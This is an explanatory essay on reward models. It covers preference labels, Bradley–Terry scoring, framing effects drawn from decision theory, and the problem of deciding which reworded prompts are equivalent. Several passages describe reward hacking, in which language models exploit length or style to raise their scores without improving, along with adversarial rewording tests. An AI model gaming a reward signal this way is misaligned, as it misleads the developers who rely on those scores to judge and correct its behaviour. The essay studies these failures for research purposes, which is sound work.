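# Reward models and equivalent prompts: what consistency to require, and what noisy preference labels can support

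## What a reward model is and how it learns from preference labels

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a number meant to track how good people find the response. The prompt is the text a user sends to a language model, such as a question or an instruction, and the response is the text the language model writes back. The score for prompt x and response y is written r(x, y).

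Developers use reward models because nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful answer. People can usually pick the better of two answers, however, and this is much easier than writing a good answer from scratch. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives this as a main reason the approach works. In the standard design it describes, the developer starts with an existing language model and adds a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the response into a single number. Training then adjusts both the model and the added layer until the numbers fit people's choices.

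### Where the labels come from

An annotator is a person who compares responses, and a preference label is the record of one choice. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), each annotator saw a prompt with two responses and rated both on a five-point scale, from 0 to 4, for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. The annotator then chose one of six degrees of preference, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other. Wang and colleagues left out a tie option because they wanted annotators to look hard at small differences, but an annotator could declare both responses invalid.

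They asked for three to five annotators per pair and averaged the three closest judgments. They then dropped pairs where even those three judgments were far apart and pairs whose average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs. So a dataset of "A beat B" records can look clean even though the annotators disagreed a fair amount, and the developer may already have removed some of that disagreement.

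Many public datasets use preference labels from a strong language model, which cost far less than labels from human annotators. Lambert reports that the two perform comparably in academic studies, but that the leading laboratories still treat their human labels as a competitive advantage. He also notes that a label from either source only marks the chosen response as better than the other one offered, and both may be wrong.

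### From choices to scores

A preference label contains no score. To get from one to the other, a developer needs an assumption about how scores produce choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength and sets the chance that A beats B at A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength of a response is e raised to the power of its score, the formula simplifies to

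P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The difference inside the brackets is the score gap. With a gap of 0, the predicted chance that the annotator chooses A is 50 percent. With a gap of 1.0 it is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73 percent, and with a gap of 3.0 it is about 95 percent.

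Training pushes these predictions toward the labels. For each label, the developer computes the loss

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

and adjusts the reward model to make the average loss smaller. Take a gap of 1.0 in favor of A. A label that agrees costs 0.31 and a label that goes the other way costs 1.31, so surprising labels pull harder. Now suppose that 100 annotators compare the same two responses and 73 choose A. Widening the gap lowers the loss on 73 labels and raises it on 27. The two pulls balance where the predicted chance is exactly 73 percent, which is a gap of about 1.0. The gap therefore carries more than the name of the winner. It also reflects how lopsided the choices were, at least if the Bradley–Terry assumption holds and there are enough labels to tell.

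Both conditions deserve some suspicion. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, useful mainly because it gives a simple loss. It also warns that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device". The warning is justified because the loss depends only on score gaps between responses to the same prompt. A prompt offset, which adds the same amount to the scores of all responses to one prompt, therefore does not change the loss.

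Regression on ratings is the main alternative. If annotators have given each response a rating s, the developer can skip the comparisons and train the score to match the rating, minimizing the squared error

(r(x, y) − s)².

With a regression loss, a score of 3.2 for a response rated 4 gives a squared error of 0.64. This loss depends on the level of the scores as well as the gaps between them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) show in *Poolwise* that the regression loss penalizes a prompt offset, a constant added to every score for a prompt, when it moves the scores away from the ratings, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss does not change with it.

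Ratings, though, are coarse. Wang and colleagues found that annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5 percent of pairs whose two responses had the same helpfulness rating.

It is unclear whether regression or Bradley–Terry training gives the better reward model. Wang and colleagues compared the two on matched data using RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. Regression on helpfulness alone reached 93.0, and the best Bradley–Terry variant trained from scratch reached 92.7. Training the regression model further with a Bradley–Terry loss gave their top result, 94.1. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) used the same underlying samples with a wider pool of starting models, and regression did much better. The near tie may be specific to the very large model that Wang and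 colleagues started from. It may also matter that the preference version of the data leaves out pairs that annotators could not separate.

Some newer reward models write a critique of the response, then derive a score from the critique. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trains both these generative reward models and conventional ones. A reader can inspect the critique, but the next step still uses the score.

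### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is to rank several responses to a prompt by score. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the top one. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) uses n = 64 in its experiments. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the language model, so any damage from an odd score is limited to the answer that one user gets.

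Developers also filter training data by score, and the result depends on how they select responses. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses to each. Keeping the best response to each prompt gives five responses. Keeping the five highest scores overall gives two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best response scored only 0.6. Selecting by overall score compares responses to different prompts, and Bradley–Terry training only loosely constrains those comparisons.

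The most consequential use of a reward model is in reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses to prompts from a dataset, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. This cycle repeats many times. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because this training can lead the language model to produce bad text that scores highly.

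*Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for an open language model, is a current example. It takes prompts from an existing preference dataset but does not use that dataset's labels in the reinforcement learning. Instead, a publicly available reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scores everything the language model writes, and the recipe subtracts a penalty for length. In a setup like this, there is no human label to correct the reward model when it makes a mistake.

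### One request in two wordings

Wu and colleagues built reWordBench to measure how reward models respond when the input changes in ways that should not matter. The rest of the discussion uses one of their examples. The original prompt is "Name two animal species that live in the ocean." and its paraphrase is "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea." The two responses are "Dolphin and shark." and "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." The benchmark counts the short response as better, presumably because the prompt asks for two species and the longer response lists three.

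In the benchmark the paraphrase step rewords the responses too. Here they stay exactly as they were, so that only the prompt differs. The scores in this table are invented:

| Prompt | "Dolphin and shark." | "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." | Score gap | Predicted preference for the short response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name two animal species that live in the ocean. | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 73% |
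| Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea. | 0.6 | 1.1 | −0.5 | 38% |

This is a ranking flip because the rewording reverses which response scores higher. If both scores had instead dropped by 0.8, the prompt offset would have changed, but the ranking and the predicted preference would have stayed the same.

The numbers are made up, but this also happens with real reward models. Wu and colleagues show that a reward model then among the best on RewardBench reversed its ranking of responses after a few words were changed without changing the meaning.

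### Rewording the prompt and rewording the response

The table changes the prompt and holds the responses fixed. One can also keep the prompt fixed and compare responses with the same meaning, such as "Dolphin and shark." and "Shark and dolphin." Both tests check whether the score depends on wording when it should depend on meaning. The two failures do different harm in reinforcement learning, because the language model in training controls only its responses, while the prompts come from a dataset.

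If the response "Shark and dolphin." happens to score 0.3 higher than "Dolphin and shark.", training will nudge the language model toward putting the shark first. That is harmless, but training acts the same way on any feature of wording that affects the score, and some of those features matter a lot. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, identifies writing style, especially length, as what language models most commonly exploit to raise their scores without getting better.

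Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested this sensitivity to length on grade-school math problems. For each problem, they collected an incorrect answer, a concise correct answer (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words on average). A reward model indifferent to length should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or padded. None of the five reward models they tested did. An older one favored the padded answers, while several newer ones favored concise answers and could score a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

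*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) calls a bias like this "harmless to read and unsafe to optimize against". It reports an experiment that trained a language model against a learned score, with four strengths of correction for length. Responses became 35 percent shorter with no correction and 34 percent longer with full correction, and the two intermediate settings fell in between, in order. Training moved the length in whichever direction raised the score, regardless of whether the answers were right.

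A language model cannot exploit differences between prompts in this way, because it cannot make the user write "Name" instead of "Identify". But it can learn different things from equivalent requests. With the invented scores above, training on the "Name" wording pushes the language model toward "Dolphin and shark." and training on the "Identify" wording pushes it toward the list. If both wordings occur in the data, these effects may partly cancel, or the language model may learn to answer "Identify" with a list, which no annotator asked for. Under best-of-n sampling the effect is immediate, and two users with the same question get different answers because one of them used a synonym.

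In longer conversations, a language model's first reply becomes part of the text that precedes its second, so training over several turns gives the model some influence over later prompts. In single exchanges, which are the standard setup, the model influences only the response. This separation between prompts and responses also means that a reward model can score consistently when responses are reworded but erratically when prompts are, or the other way round, so a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

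This raises the technical question of whether a developer can remove the inconsistency with a limited number of labels and annotators who disagree, and the normative question of which inconsistencies should be removed. Swapping "Name" for "Identify" looks like an easy case, since the ranking should probably stay the same. Other rewordings change the tone, how expert the user seems or how much detail the user seems to want, and a careful annotator might then rank the responses differently.

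## Whether a preference should stay the same when the wording changes

Economists and psychologists have argued for more than forty years about whether people's preferences should stay the same when the wording changes. They start from a principle so basic that theories of rational choice usually leave it unstated. The economist Kenneth Arrow (1981), in *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics*, called it extensionality. It holds that a person's choice should depend on the available options and not on how someone describes them. His example is a consumer whose income doubles at the same time as every price. All the numbers change, but the consumer can afford the same goods, so economists assume that the purchases stay the same.

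Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the same principle invariance in their 1986 paper *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*. Two descriptions of one choice should lead to the same preference, and two descriptions describe the same choice if the person choosing would see them that way on reflection. Tversky and Kahneman note that theorists had given up other axioms of rational choice to fit what people actually do, but had all kept invariance.

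### The disease problem

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) provides the best-known evidence that people violate invariance. Students read that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and chose between two programs to fight it. One group read descriptions of the programs' outcomes in terms of lives saved, and the other in terms of deaths.

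| Group | Sure program | Chose it | Risky program | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 152 students | "200 people will be saved" | 72% | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 28% |
| 155 students | "400 people will die" | 22% | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 78% |

With 600 people at risk, saving 200 means that 400 die, so the two sure programs are the same, and so are the two risky ones. Yet most of one group chose the sure program, while most of the other chose the risky one. A shift like this between descriptions that are supposed to be equivalent is called a framing effect. It also occurs among experts. Arrow reports a study in which 84 percent of physicians preferred surgery to radiation for cancer when they saw survival rates, but only 50 percent did when they saw the same outcomes expressed as death rates.

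Tversky and Kahneman defend the norm with an analogy. If one mountain looks taller than its neighbor from one spot and shorter from another, at least one impression is wrong, and a traveler can know this without knowing either height. They also show that inconsistency can cost people money. In another problem, 150 students made one choice about gains and one about losses, and 73 percent picked a pair of options that together gave a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. Only 3 percent picked the pair that gave the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. When 86 other people saw the combined odds and amounts for each pair, all of them chose the better pair.

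Still, Tversky and Kahneman did not conclude that every reversal is irrational, since it takes effort to look for all the other ways to describe a problem. They also admitted that the norm requires people to remove an inconsistency but does not determine which preference they should give up.

### When the wording carries information

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that a framing effect counts against someone's rationality only if the descriptions are information-equivalent, meaning that a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. They consider logical equivalence too weak a test, because two descriptions can be true in exactly the same circumstances and still give a listener different evidence, since speakers do not choose between them at random.

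In one experiment, the experimenter asked each participant to pour water from a full cup into an empty one, then to place either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" at the edge of the table. Both cups held the same amount after the pouring, but participants who heard "half-empty" were more likely to choose the cup that had started full. The phrase therefore conveys information about the cup's history beyond its logical content.

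*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) reviews later work that links such inferences to framing effects. In a 2017 experiment, people valued a basketball player more highly if he "made 40% of shots" than if he "missed 60%". A second group guessed how a typical player performs, and guessed lower after reading "made". A third group saw both percentages for the player, rather than only one, along with one of these guesses. Their ratings differed in the same way as the first group's, so the inference about typical players was enough to produce the effect.

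Levy (2022) argues in *Framing provides reasons* that framing can act as testimony. A speaker's framing can implicitly state an opinion, and a rational listener takes opinions into account.

A defender of invariance can accept nearly all of this. If "half-empty" carries extra information, the listener has different evidence in the two cases, and no version of the norm requires the same response to different evidence. The argument also does little to explain the disease problem. McKenzie and colleagues concede that nobody has established that information leakage explains choices between a sure option and a gamble. Both programs are described in the same frame, so the listener would have to infer from talk of lives saved that the sure program in particular is better, and it is hard to see why they would.

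### Whether readers take the two disease wordings as equivalent

Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, disputes the arithmetic that makes the two wordings equivalent. That arithmetic takes "200 people will be saved" to mean exactly 200, but in ordinary English a number often means "at least" that many. In an experiment first published in 2014, Mandel gave people a version of the problem about a war-torn region and asked how they had read the number in the sure option. Sixty-four percent answered "at least" and 30 percent "exactly". On the "at least" reading, the two sure options differ, because saving at least 200 people is better than a program under which at least 400 die. The framing effect appeared only among people who read the number this way. When Mandel wrote out both halves of the sure option, so that 200 people would be saved and 400 would not, most people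 read the number as exact and the effect disappeared.

Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, tested the simpler fix of putting "exactly" before the number. In Mandel's data, the framing effect was 32 percentage points without the word and 16 with it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Simmons and Nelson repeated the procedure with about 98 people per condition, compared with Mandel's 38 or so, and still found a strong framing effect. A colleague of theirs also used "exactly" with 250 students over two years of classes. When the sure option was described as saving 200 lives, 63 percent chose it, compared with 25 percent when it was described as letting 400 people die.

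This is a serious problem for the claim that the "at least" reading explains the whole effect. Mandel's result with both halves written out still stands, but that wording makes the number exact and also shows every reader both the lives saved and the lives lost, which leaves hardly any difference in framing to test. The disease problem is probably a real violation of invariance, though the arithmetic alone does not prove it.

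### Preferences that people have not settled

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further in *Frame It Again* (2020) and a later article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. He argues that some framing effects are rational because people have preferences about outcomes as described, and the same outcome can deserve different responses under different descriptions. The best candidates are conflicts of values. McKenzie and colleagues use Sartre's example of a student who must choose between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying to support his mother. Leaving is better if the choice is seen as a question of social duty, but staying is better if it is seen as a question of what a son owes his mother. Bermúdez thinks a rational person should be able to take both perspectives and may not be able to reduce them to one ranking.

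Several commentaries on the article dispute this. *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality* (2022) points out that the people in Bermúdez's examples know that both frames describe the same outcome, which removes the reason for keeping the two preferences separate. Zultan (2022) argues that Bermúdez confuses preferences over outcomes with preferences over aspects of outcomes. On this account, Sartre's student cares about both his country and his mother and has to trade one against the other, as in any hard choice. Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, also finds the case unconvincing and complains that Bermúdez hardly examines whether the frames are equivalent.

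These replies are strong against the idea that people have two firm and opposite preferences, but weaker against the more modest idea, which McKenzie and colleagues defend, that people often have no settled preference. Suppose a user cares two to three times as much about accuracy as about brevity, but has no more precise view. Response A rates 5 for both qualities. Response B rates 4 for accuracy and 6 for brevity, and A beats it at either end of the range (15 to 14 if accuracy counts double, 20 to 18 if it counts triple). Response C rates 4 for accuracy and 7.5 for brevity, so A loses by 15 to 15.5 at one end and wins by 20 to 19.5 at the other. The user's values do not decide between A and C, so neither pick is a mistake if the user chooses A under one wording and C under another.

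A reward model cannot represent this kind of indecision. It either scores one response higher or gives both exactly the same score, and the smallest improvement to one response breaks the tie. A person torn between A and C will usually still be torn after someone corrects a comma in A. Because the model has to rank A and C even when the user has no preference, a ranking flip between them is a much less serious fault than a flip between A and B.

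There may still be a reason to keep a preference the same when the wording changes. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that once people have made an arbitrary choice, they stick to it to avoid combinations of choices that would leave them worse off. A developer who does not want equivalent prompts to push a language model in opposite directions could sensibly do the same.

### Predicting annotators or representing considered preferences

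In their 1986 paper, Tversky and Kahneman concluded that no single theory can both describe how people choose and prescribe how they should, because rationality requires invariance and people violate it. A single reward model has the same problem. To predict annotators, it should reproduce their framing effects, but to represent their considered preferences, meaning what they would choose after seeing both wordings and thinking about them, it should leave out the effects they would disown.

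The two purposes can conflict sharply. Suppose a developer treats the 307 choices in the disease problem as preference labels, with the two programs as the responses. A Bradley–Terry model whose scores can depend on the wording fits a score gap of 0.94 in favor of the sure program for the first group and −1.27 for the second. Its average loss is 0.56 per label. An invariant model has to use one gap for both groups. Its loss is lowest when it predicts that 47 percent will choose the sure program under either wording, and that loss is 0.69, about the same as predicting 50 percent. A developer who selects reward models by how well they predict labels would reject the invariant one. Framing effects this large are presumably rare in preference data, but the conflict exists wherever wording affects annotators' choices.

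The 47 percent is an average over two groups that happened to be about the same size, and it does not represent anyone's considered preference either. If nine-tenths of the labels had come from the "saved" wording, the invariant model would have predicted 67 percent. Fitting one answer to inconsistent labels makes the model consistent, but its answer depends on which wordings were common in the data.

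We can learn what people would choose on reflection only by asking them, and the evidence so far is mixed. *Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) says that people who see their conflicting answers wish to be consistent, even though both answers still appeal to them. McKenzie and colleagues reply that this claim rested on anecdote. They cite a 1993 study of people who had shown the framing effect in the disease problem. In one experiment, 69 percent of these people agreed that the two versions called for the same answer, but in another only 47 percent did.

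In one of their own experiments, McKenzie and colleagues found that 45 percent of participants rated ground beef differently depending on whether the label was "85% lean" or "15% fat". When the experimenters then showed the two descriptions side by side and explained that only the wording differed, just 15 percent of participants changed a rating. Arguments for and against invariance had very little effect, though McKenzie and colleagues warn that this result may depend on how they phrased the arguments, and that a study with a different approach produced rather different results.

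People's considered preferences may still show some framing effects. Some people keep their different answers because they think the wording gave them relevant information, and they may be right. Kahneman later described a more lenient form of invariance, which lets the person choosing decide, "after due consideration of both problems", whether the difference in wording should matter. By that standard, a framing effect in a reward model would count as an error if annotators who saw both prompts would stop answering them differently.

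Framing in the response needs stricter treatment than framing in the prompt. People rate a medical treatment more favorably when they read that 85 percent of patients survive than when they read that 15 percent die. If a reward model reproduces this effect, as one that predicts annotators perfectly would, reinforcement learning pushes the language model toward the survival phrasing. When a doctor talks about survival, the phrasing is some evidence that the doctor thinks well of the treatment. Patients may draw the same conclusion from a language model that uses the phrasing because training rewarded it, and they would be misled.

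### One question from a novice and from an expert

The case for letting the wording of a prompt matter is easiest to see with two people who ask the same thing. A novice writes, "How do I find out which folders are taking up all the space on my Linux computer?" An expert writes, "How do I list directories by disk usage, largest first, on Linux?" A directory is a folder, and the same command answers both. Now compare two responses. The short one is only the command:

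`du -xh / | sort -rh | head -20`

The long response gives the same command as the short one, but also explains how to open a terminal and read the output, and warns against deleting system folders to free up space. The expert will probably prefer the short response, since the additions are padding for them. With only the short response, the novice may not know where to type the command, and could do real damage by acting on its output.

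The difference comes from what the wording suggests about the person, not from the literal question, just as "half-empty" suggests something about the cup. A reward model that ranked the two responses the same way for both prompts would be invariant but would serve one of the users badly. Both users would still prefer a command that works to one that fails, so the wording should not change how the model ranks responses on correctness.

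The wording is only evidence of the user's experience, however, and a reward model should not give it too much weight. Suppose 80 percent of novices prefer the long response, 80 percent of experts prefer the short one, and three-quarters of the people who use the plain wording are novices. Then the chance that someone who uses it prefers the long response is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 65 percent. A reward model that predicted 95 percent would be far too confident. These figures are invented, but a developer could estimate real ones by asking users about their experience and collecting their preferences separately.

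The choice between "Name" and "Identify" in the earlier example gives no obvious clue about which answer the user needs, so the case for invariance is strongest there. Many pairs of prompts fall between this case and those where the wording clearly matters, and the developer needs some way to decide whether they are equivalent.

### Agreement as evidence of competence

If inconsistency reveals an error even when nobody knows the right answer, perhaps consistency can measure competence where right answers are hard to get. Caspar Oesterheld, who works on philosophical reasoning in language models, argues for this. For example, experts disagree about whether insects are conscious, so it is unclear how to reward an answer. They can agree much more easily that two versions of the question deserve the same answer, and a program can check whether a model gives the same answer to both.

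Oesterheld tested the idea on language models acting as judges, comparing their ratings of 398 critiques in philosophy and similar subjects with their ratings of lightly reworded versions. Rewording a critique corresponds to rewording a response, not a prompt. Across 32 models, the judges that made more ranking errors tended to be less consistent, with a correlation of 0.38, which accounts for about 14 percent of the variation. The correlation fell to 0.19 when he included one extremely inconsistent model. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, was among the most consistent.

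He then kept the model fixed and varied its instructions and sampling settings, which comes closer to testing whether training for consistency would improve judgment. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.24 for GPT-5 Nano and only 0.03 for Claude Haiku 3. The two seem to be related in some models, but far too weakly to use consistency as a substitute for accuracy.

Consistency across wordings is probably only weakly related to accuracy. Suppose a judge compares pairs of responses under two wordings, and the same response in each pair is better under both. Whenever the judge's two verdicts differ, exactly one is wrong. If they differ on 20 percent of pairs, at least 10 percent of all verdicts are wrong, so accuracy cannot exceed 90 percent. But high agreement does not guarantee high accuracy. If errors under the two wordings are independent, a judge that is right 90 percent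 of the time gives the same verdict under both wordings on 82 percent of pairs (0.9² + 0.1²), and so does a judge that is wrong 90 percent of the time.

In practice, errors are often not independent, which makes high agreement even less informative. A judge that always picks the shorter response, an extreme form of the bias that Fein and colleagues found, will reach the same wrong verdict however the prompt is worded.

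A judge can avoid contradicting itself by giving every critique the same rating, so Oesterheld divides his measure of inconsistency by how much the judge's ratings vary across the whole dataset. He acknowledges that a judge can improve its result on this corrected measure by giving more extreme ratings, without becoming any more careful about wording.

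## Deciding which prompts count as equivalent

Before testing whether a reward model treats equivalent prompts alike, a developer has to decide which prompts are equivalent, and that decision can greatly change the result. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) studied programs that swap words for synonyms until a text classifier changes its answer. The programs are meant to preserve meaning, but one of them turned a film critic's "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". When Morris and colleagues tightened the program's limits on meaning and grammar to match human judgment, its success rate fell from over 80 percent to under 20 percent.

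### Ways to produce rewordings

Fixed templates are the safest way to vary a prompt without changing its meaning. In reWordBench, Wu and colleagues put ten quotation marks on each side of a text, add spaces around the punctuation, or append "and true is true" several times. Hardly anyone would say these changes alter the request. But users rarely write like this, and a reward model could ignore stray quotation marks and still score a response differently when the prompt says "Identify" instead of "Name". Some templates also change more than the formatting. One puts the better response before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it, so the prompt now contains its own answer.

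Machine paraphrase gives more natural rewordings but doesn't guarantee that they keep the original meaning. Wu and colleagues told a language model to keep the meaning completely unchanged, but checked only a small number of results by hand. In their ocean example, the paraphrase of the longer response no longer describes the animals as common. That omission is harmless, but some other changes in meaning are harmful.

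Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, measured how often paraphrases of factual questions keep the original meaning, using the language model DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. It accepted 65 percent of the paraphrases by a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and 99 percent of those by Qwen3-8B, but many of Qwen3-8B's were near-copies. DeepSeek-V3's own paraphrases were varied and it accepted 96 percent of them, though it was judging its own work. Yu and colleagues also trained a paraphraser to find wordings that lead other models into errors. The judge accepted 87 percent of its paraphrases, and human annotators accepted 83 percent in a sample of 100 questions. By the annotators' figure, about one in six of these paraphrases asks a different question, and a reward model that changes its ranking of the responses to one of those may be correct.

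Equivalence is fairly clear for factual questions, because the right answer has to stay the same. Yu and colleagues could therefore let their paraphraser use archaic language and double negatives. Archaic wording doesn't change the answer to a question about the capital of France, but it might change the best reply to a request for advice. Morris and colleagues point out that replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves a passage's meaning but changes the right answer if the task is to tell modern English from Early Modern English.

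Back-translation translates a text into another language and back, and Wu and colleagues do this five times through Spanish. This can change the meaning when the other language uses one word for things that English distinguishes. Spanish uses "escalera" for both a ladder and a staircase, so a question about ladder safety could come back as one about stairs. Wu and colleagues also convert text to speech and back, which turned "sharks" into "sharps", and delete words at random. One deletion left "Common animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins," a false claim that the original did not make.

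### Similarity between texts

Wu and colleagues filter out bad rewordings from back-translation, the speech round trip and word deletion by requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between the original and the new text. A model called an encoder turns each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The "sharps" and "common animals" sentences come from transformations subject to this filter, so they presumably passed it.

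*The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the same measure for the opposite purpose, to find prompts that look alike but differ in meaning. Its benchmark, Contrast Instructions, uses these prompts to test whether a reward model responds to changes in what a prompt asks. It keeps pairs with a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9. In one pair, one prompt asks for the three primary colors in the subtractive color model and the other asks for those in the additive model, so the correct answers have no color in common.

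The similarity scores in the two benchmarks are on different scales, because Wu and colleagues use the Universal Sentence Encoder and Shen and colleagues use SimCSE. The benchmarks therefore don't necessarily contradict each other when one treats a pair at 0.8 as equivalent and the other treats a pair at 0.8 as different. The pairs also come from different sources. A similarity of 0.8 between a sentence and its back-translation is better evidence of shared meaning than 0.8 between two questions that different people wrote.

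Putting both on one scale would still not settle which prompts are equivalent. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, changed only the key fact in correct answers to questions. An encoder gave the contradictory pairs an average similarity of 0.91, since the topic and nearly all the words were the same. Morris and colleagues found that people accepted edits as meaning-preserving only at a similarity of about 0.98 on the encoder used in that study. A limit that strict would probably exclude many good paraphrases, and it might still allow a changed number in a long prompt.

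### Entailment in both directions

Entailment is closer to the ordinary idea of having the same meaning. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, so two texts that entail each other are true in exactly the same circumstances. Researchers mostly use this test to group answers to a question. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares such groups with groups made by people, and the two agree on 80 to 89 percent of pairs, depending on the classifier and the data.

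Entailment models often err in the opposite direction from similarity scores. Hoche and colleagues paired short correct answers with much longer ones, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence naming Paris as the French capital. Entailment models gave these pairs an average score of only 0.29. Hoche and colleagues conclude that a test of equivalence has to take the question into account, because the extra words make no difference to someone who asked for the capital.

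Questions and commands are neither true nor false, so a developer can't judge whether two prompts are equivalent by comparing when each is true. The developer can instead check whether every response that satisfies one prompt also satisfies the other. "Name two ocean animals" and "Name at least two ocean animals" fail this test because a list of three satisfies only the second. The novice's and the expert's questions about disk space pass because the same command answers both, but the test doesn't account for what the wording suggests about the person asking.

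### Defining equivalence by what people prefer

People can take such things into account, but the developer's question matters. Morris and colleagues advise against asking whether two texts are similar, because people may say yes even when a few changed words alter the meaning. They instead asked people whether edits made by two well-known programs preserved meaning. The average ratings were 3.28 and 2.70, on a scale where 4 means "agree".

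Even a good question about meaning is not quite the one a developer needs answered, which is whether people would rank the responses the same way. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) builds this into its definition. Take a prompt x with a better response y₁ and a worse response y₂, and let h be the score that represents true human preferences. A change that turns these into x′, y₁′ and y₂′ preserves meaning if the new responses keep the substance of the old ones and

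h(x, y₁) > h(x, y₂) and h(x′, y₁′) > h(x′, y₂′).

Whether two prompts are equivalent depends on the responses being compared. Suppose a novice and an expert ask the same question about disk space, each in their own words. If novices prefer a long response and experts prefer a short one, the prompts are not equivalent for that pair of responses, and a reward model can rank the responses differently for each prompt without being wrong. The same prompts are equivalent when the choice is between a command that works and one that fails.

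The definition counts a change to a prompt as meaning-preserving only if it does not reverse the human ranking. The ranking therefore stays the same under any meaning-preserving change by definition. No observation could contradict that, so the definition cannot support the claim that preferences ought to stay the same.

It also places no condition on the new prompt. "Name two ocean predators" asks for something different from "Name two animal species that live in the ocean", but "Dolphin and shark." should still beat a list of three animals under either prompt, so the change would count as meaning-preserving for this pair. That is fine for a test of rankings, but it would be a poor reason to require equal scores.

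The definition is also expensive to apply. Nobody can observe h directly, so a developer needs preference labels under both wordings, and with those labels the developer can test the reward model without a theory of equivalence. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* instead has GPT-4o paraphrase the responses, with an instruction to preserve their meaning. It also tests another kind of change, which adds a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one.

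In one example, the question is when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed. The better response gives August 2, 1776, with an added warning that it may be harmful or misleading. The worse one gives July 4, with an added claim that it is helpful and safe. The dates haven't changed, but a correct answer with a warning not to trust it is arguably worse than the same answer without one. A reader who doesn't know the date has some reason to prefer the July 4 response. Researchers would need to ask people whether they still rank the two responses the same way.

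A developer can avoid a circular definition of equivalence by describing the allowed changes to a prompt without mentioning preferences, then checking on a sample whether preferences stay the same. For example, the claim that swapping synonyms doesn't change people's rankings could then turn out to be false.

### How small steps add up

Suppose a developer has a good test of whether two prompts are close enough in meaning, and requires equal scores whenever a pair passes. This sounds modest, but it has a serious flaw. Equality is transitive, which means that if a equals b and b equals c, then a equals c. Closeness in meaning is not transitive, as this chain shows:

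| Prompt | Score gap in favor of "Dolphin and shark." | Share preferring it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Name two animal species that live in the ocean. | 1.0 | 73% |
| B. Name a couple of animal species that live in the ocean. | 0.7 | 67% |
| C. Name a few animal species that live in the ocean. | 0.2 | 55% |
| D. Name some animal species that live in the ocean. | −0.1 | 48% |
| E. What are some common animals in the ocean? | −0.6 | 35% |

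The other response is the list of sharks, whales and dolphins. The numbers are invented to represent what careful annotators might choose. Many people would accept each prompt as a rewording of the one above it. But A asks for exactly two species, which favors the short response, while E asks for common animals, which favors the list.

If neighboring prompts must get equal scores, then for every response y

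r(A, y) = r(B, y) = r(C, y) = r(D, y) = r(E, y),

so A and E get the same scores although they ask for different things. Given equal numbers of labels for the five prompts, the best that such a reward model can do is to predict 56 percent for all of them. That is much too low for A and much too high for E. Demanding only the same score gap or the same ranking doesn't help, because those requirements also carry over from one link to the next.

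Real labels contain chains like this. In a public dataset of Quora questions, annotators marked two questions as duplicates if the same answer would serve both. Chen, Ji and Evans (2020), in *Finding Friends and Flipping Frenemies*, assumed that duplication is transitive and looked for contradictions. Among about 364,000 training pairs, they found 88 that annotators had marked as different even though a chain of duplicates connected them. They relabeled all 88 as duplicates.

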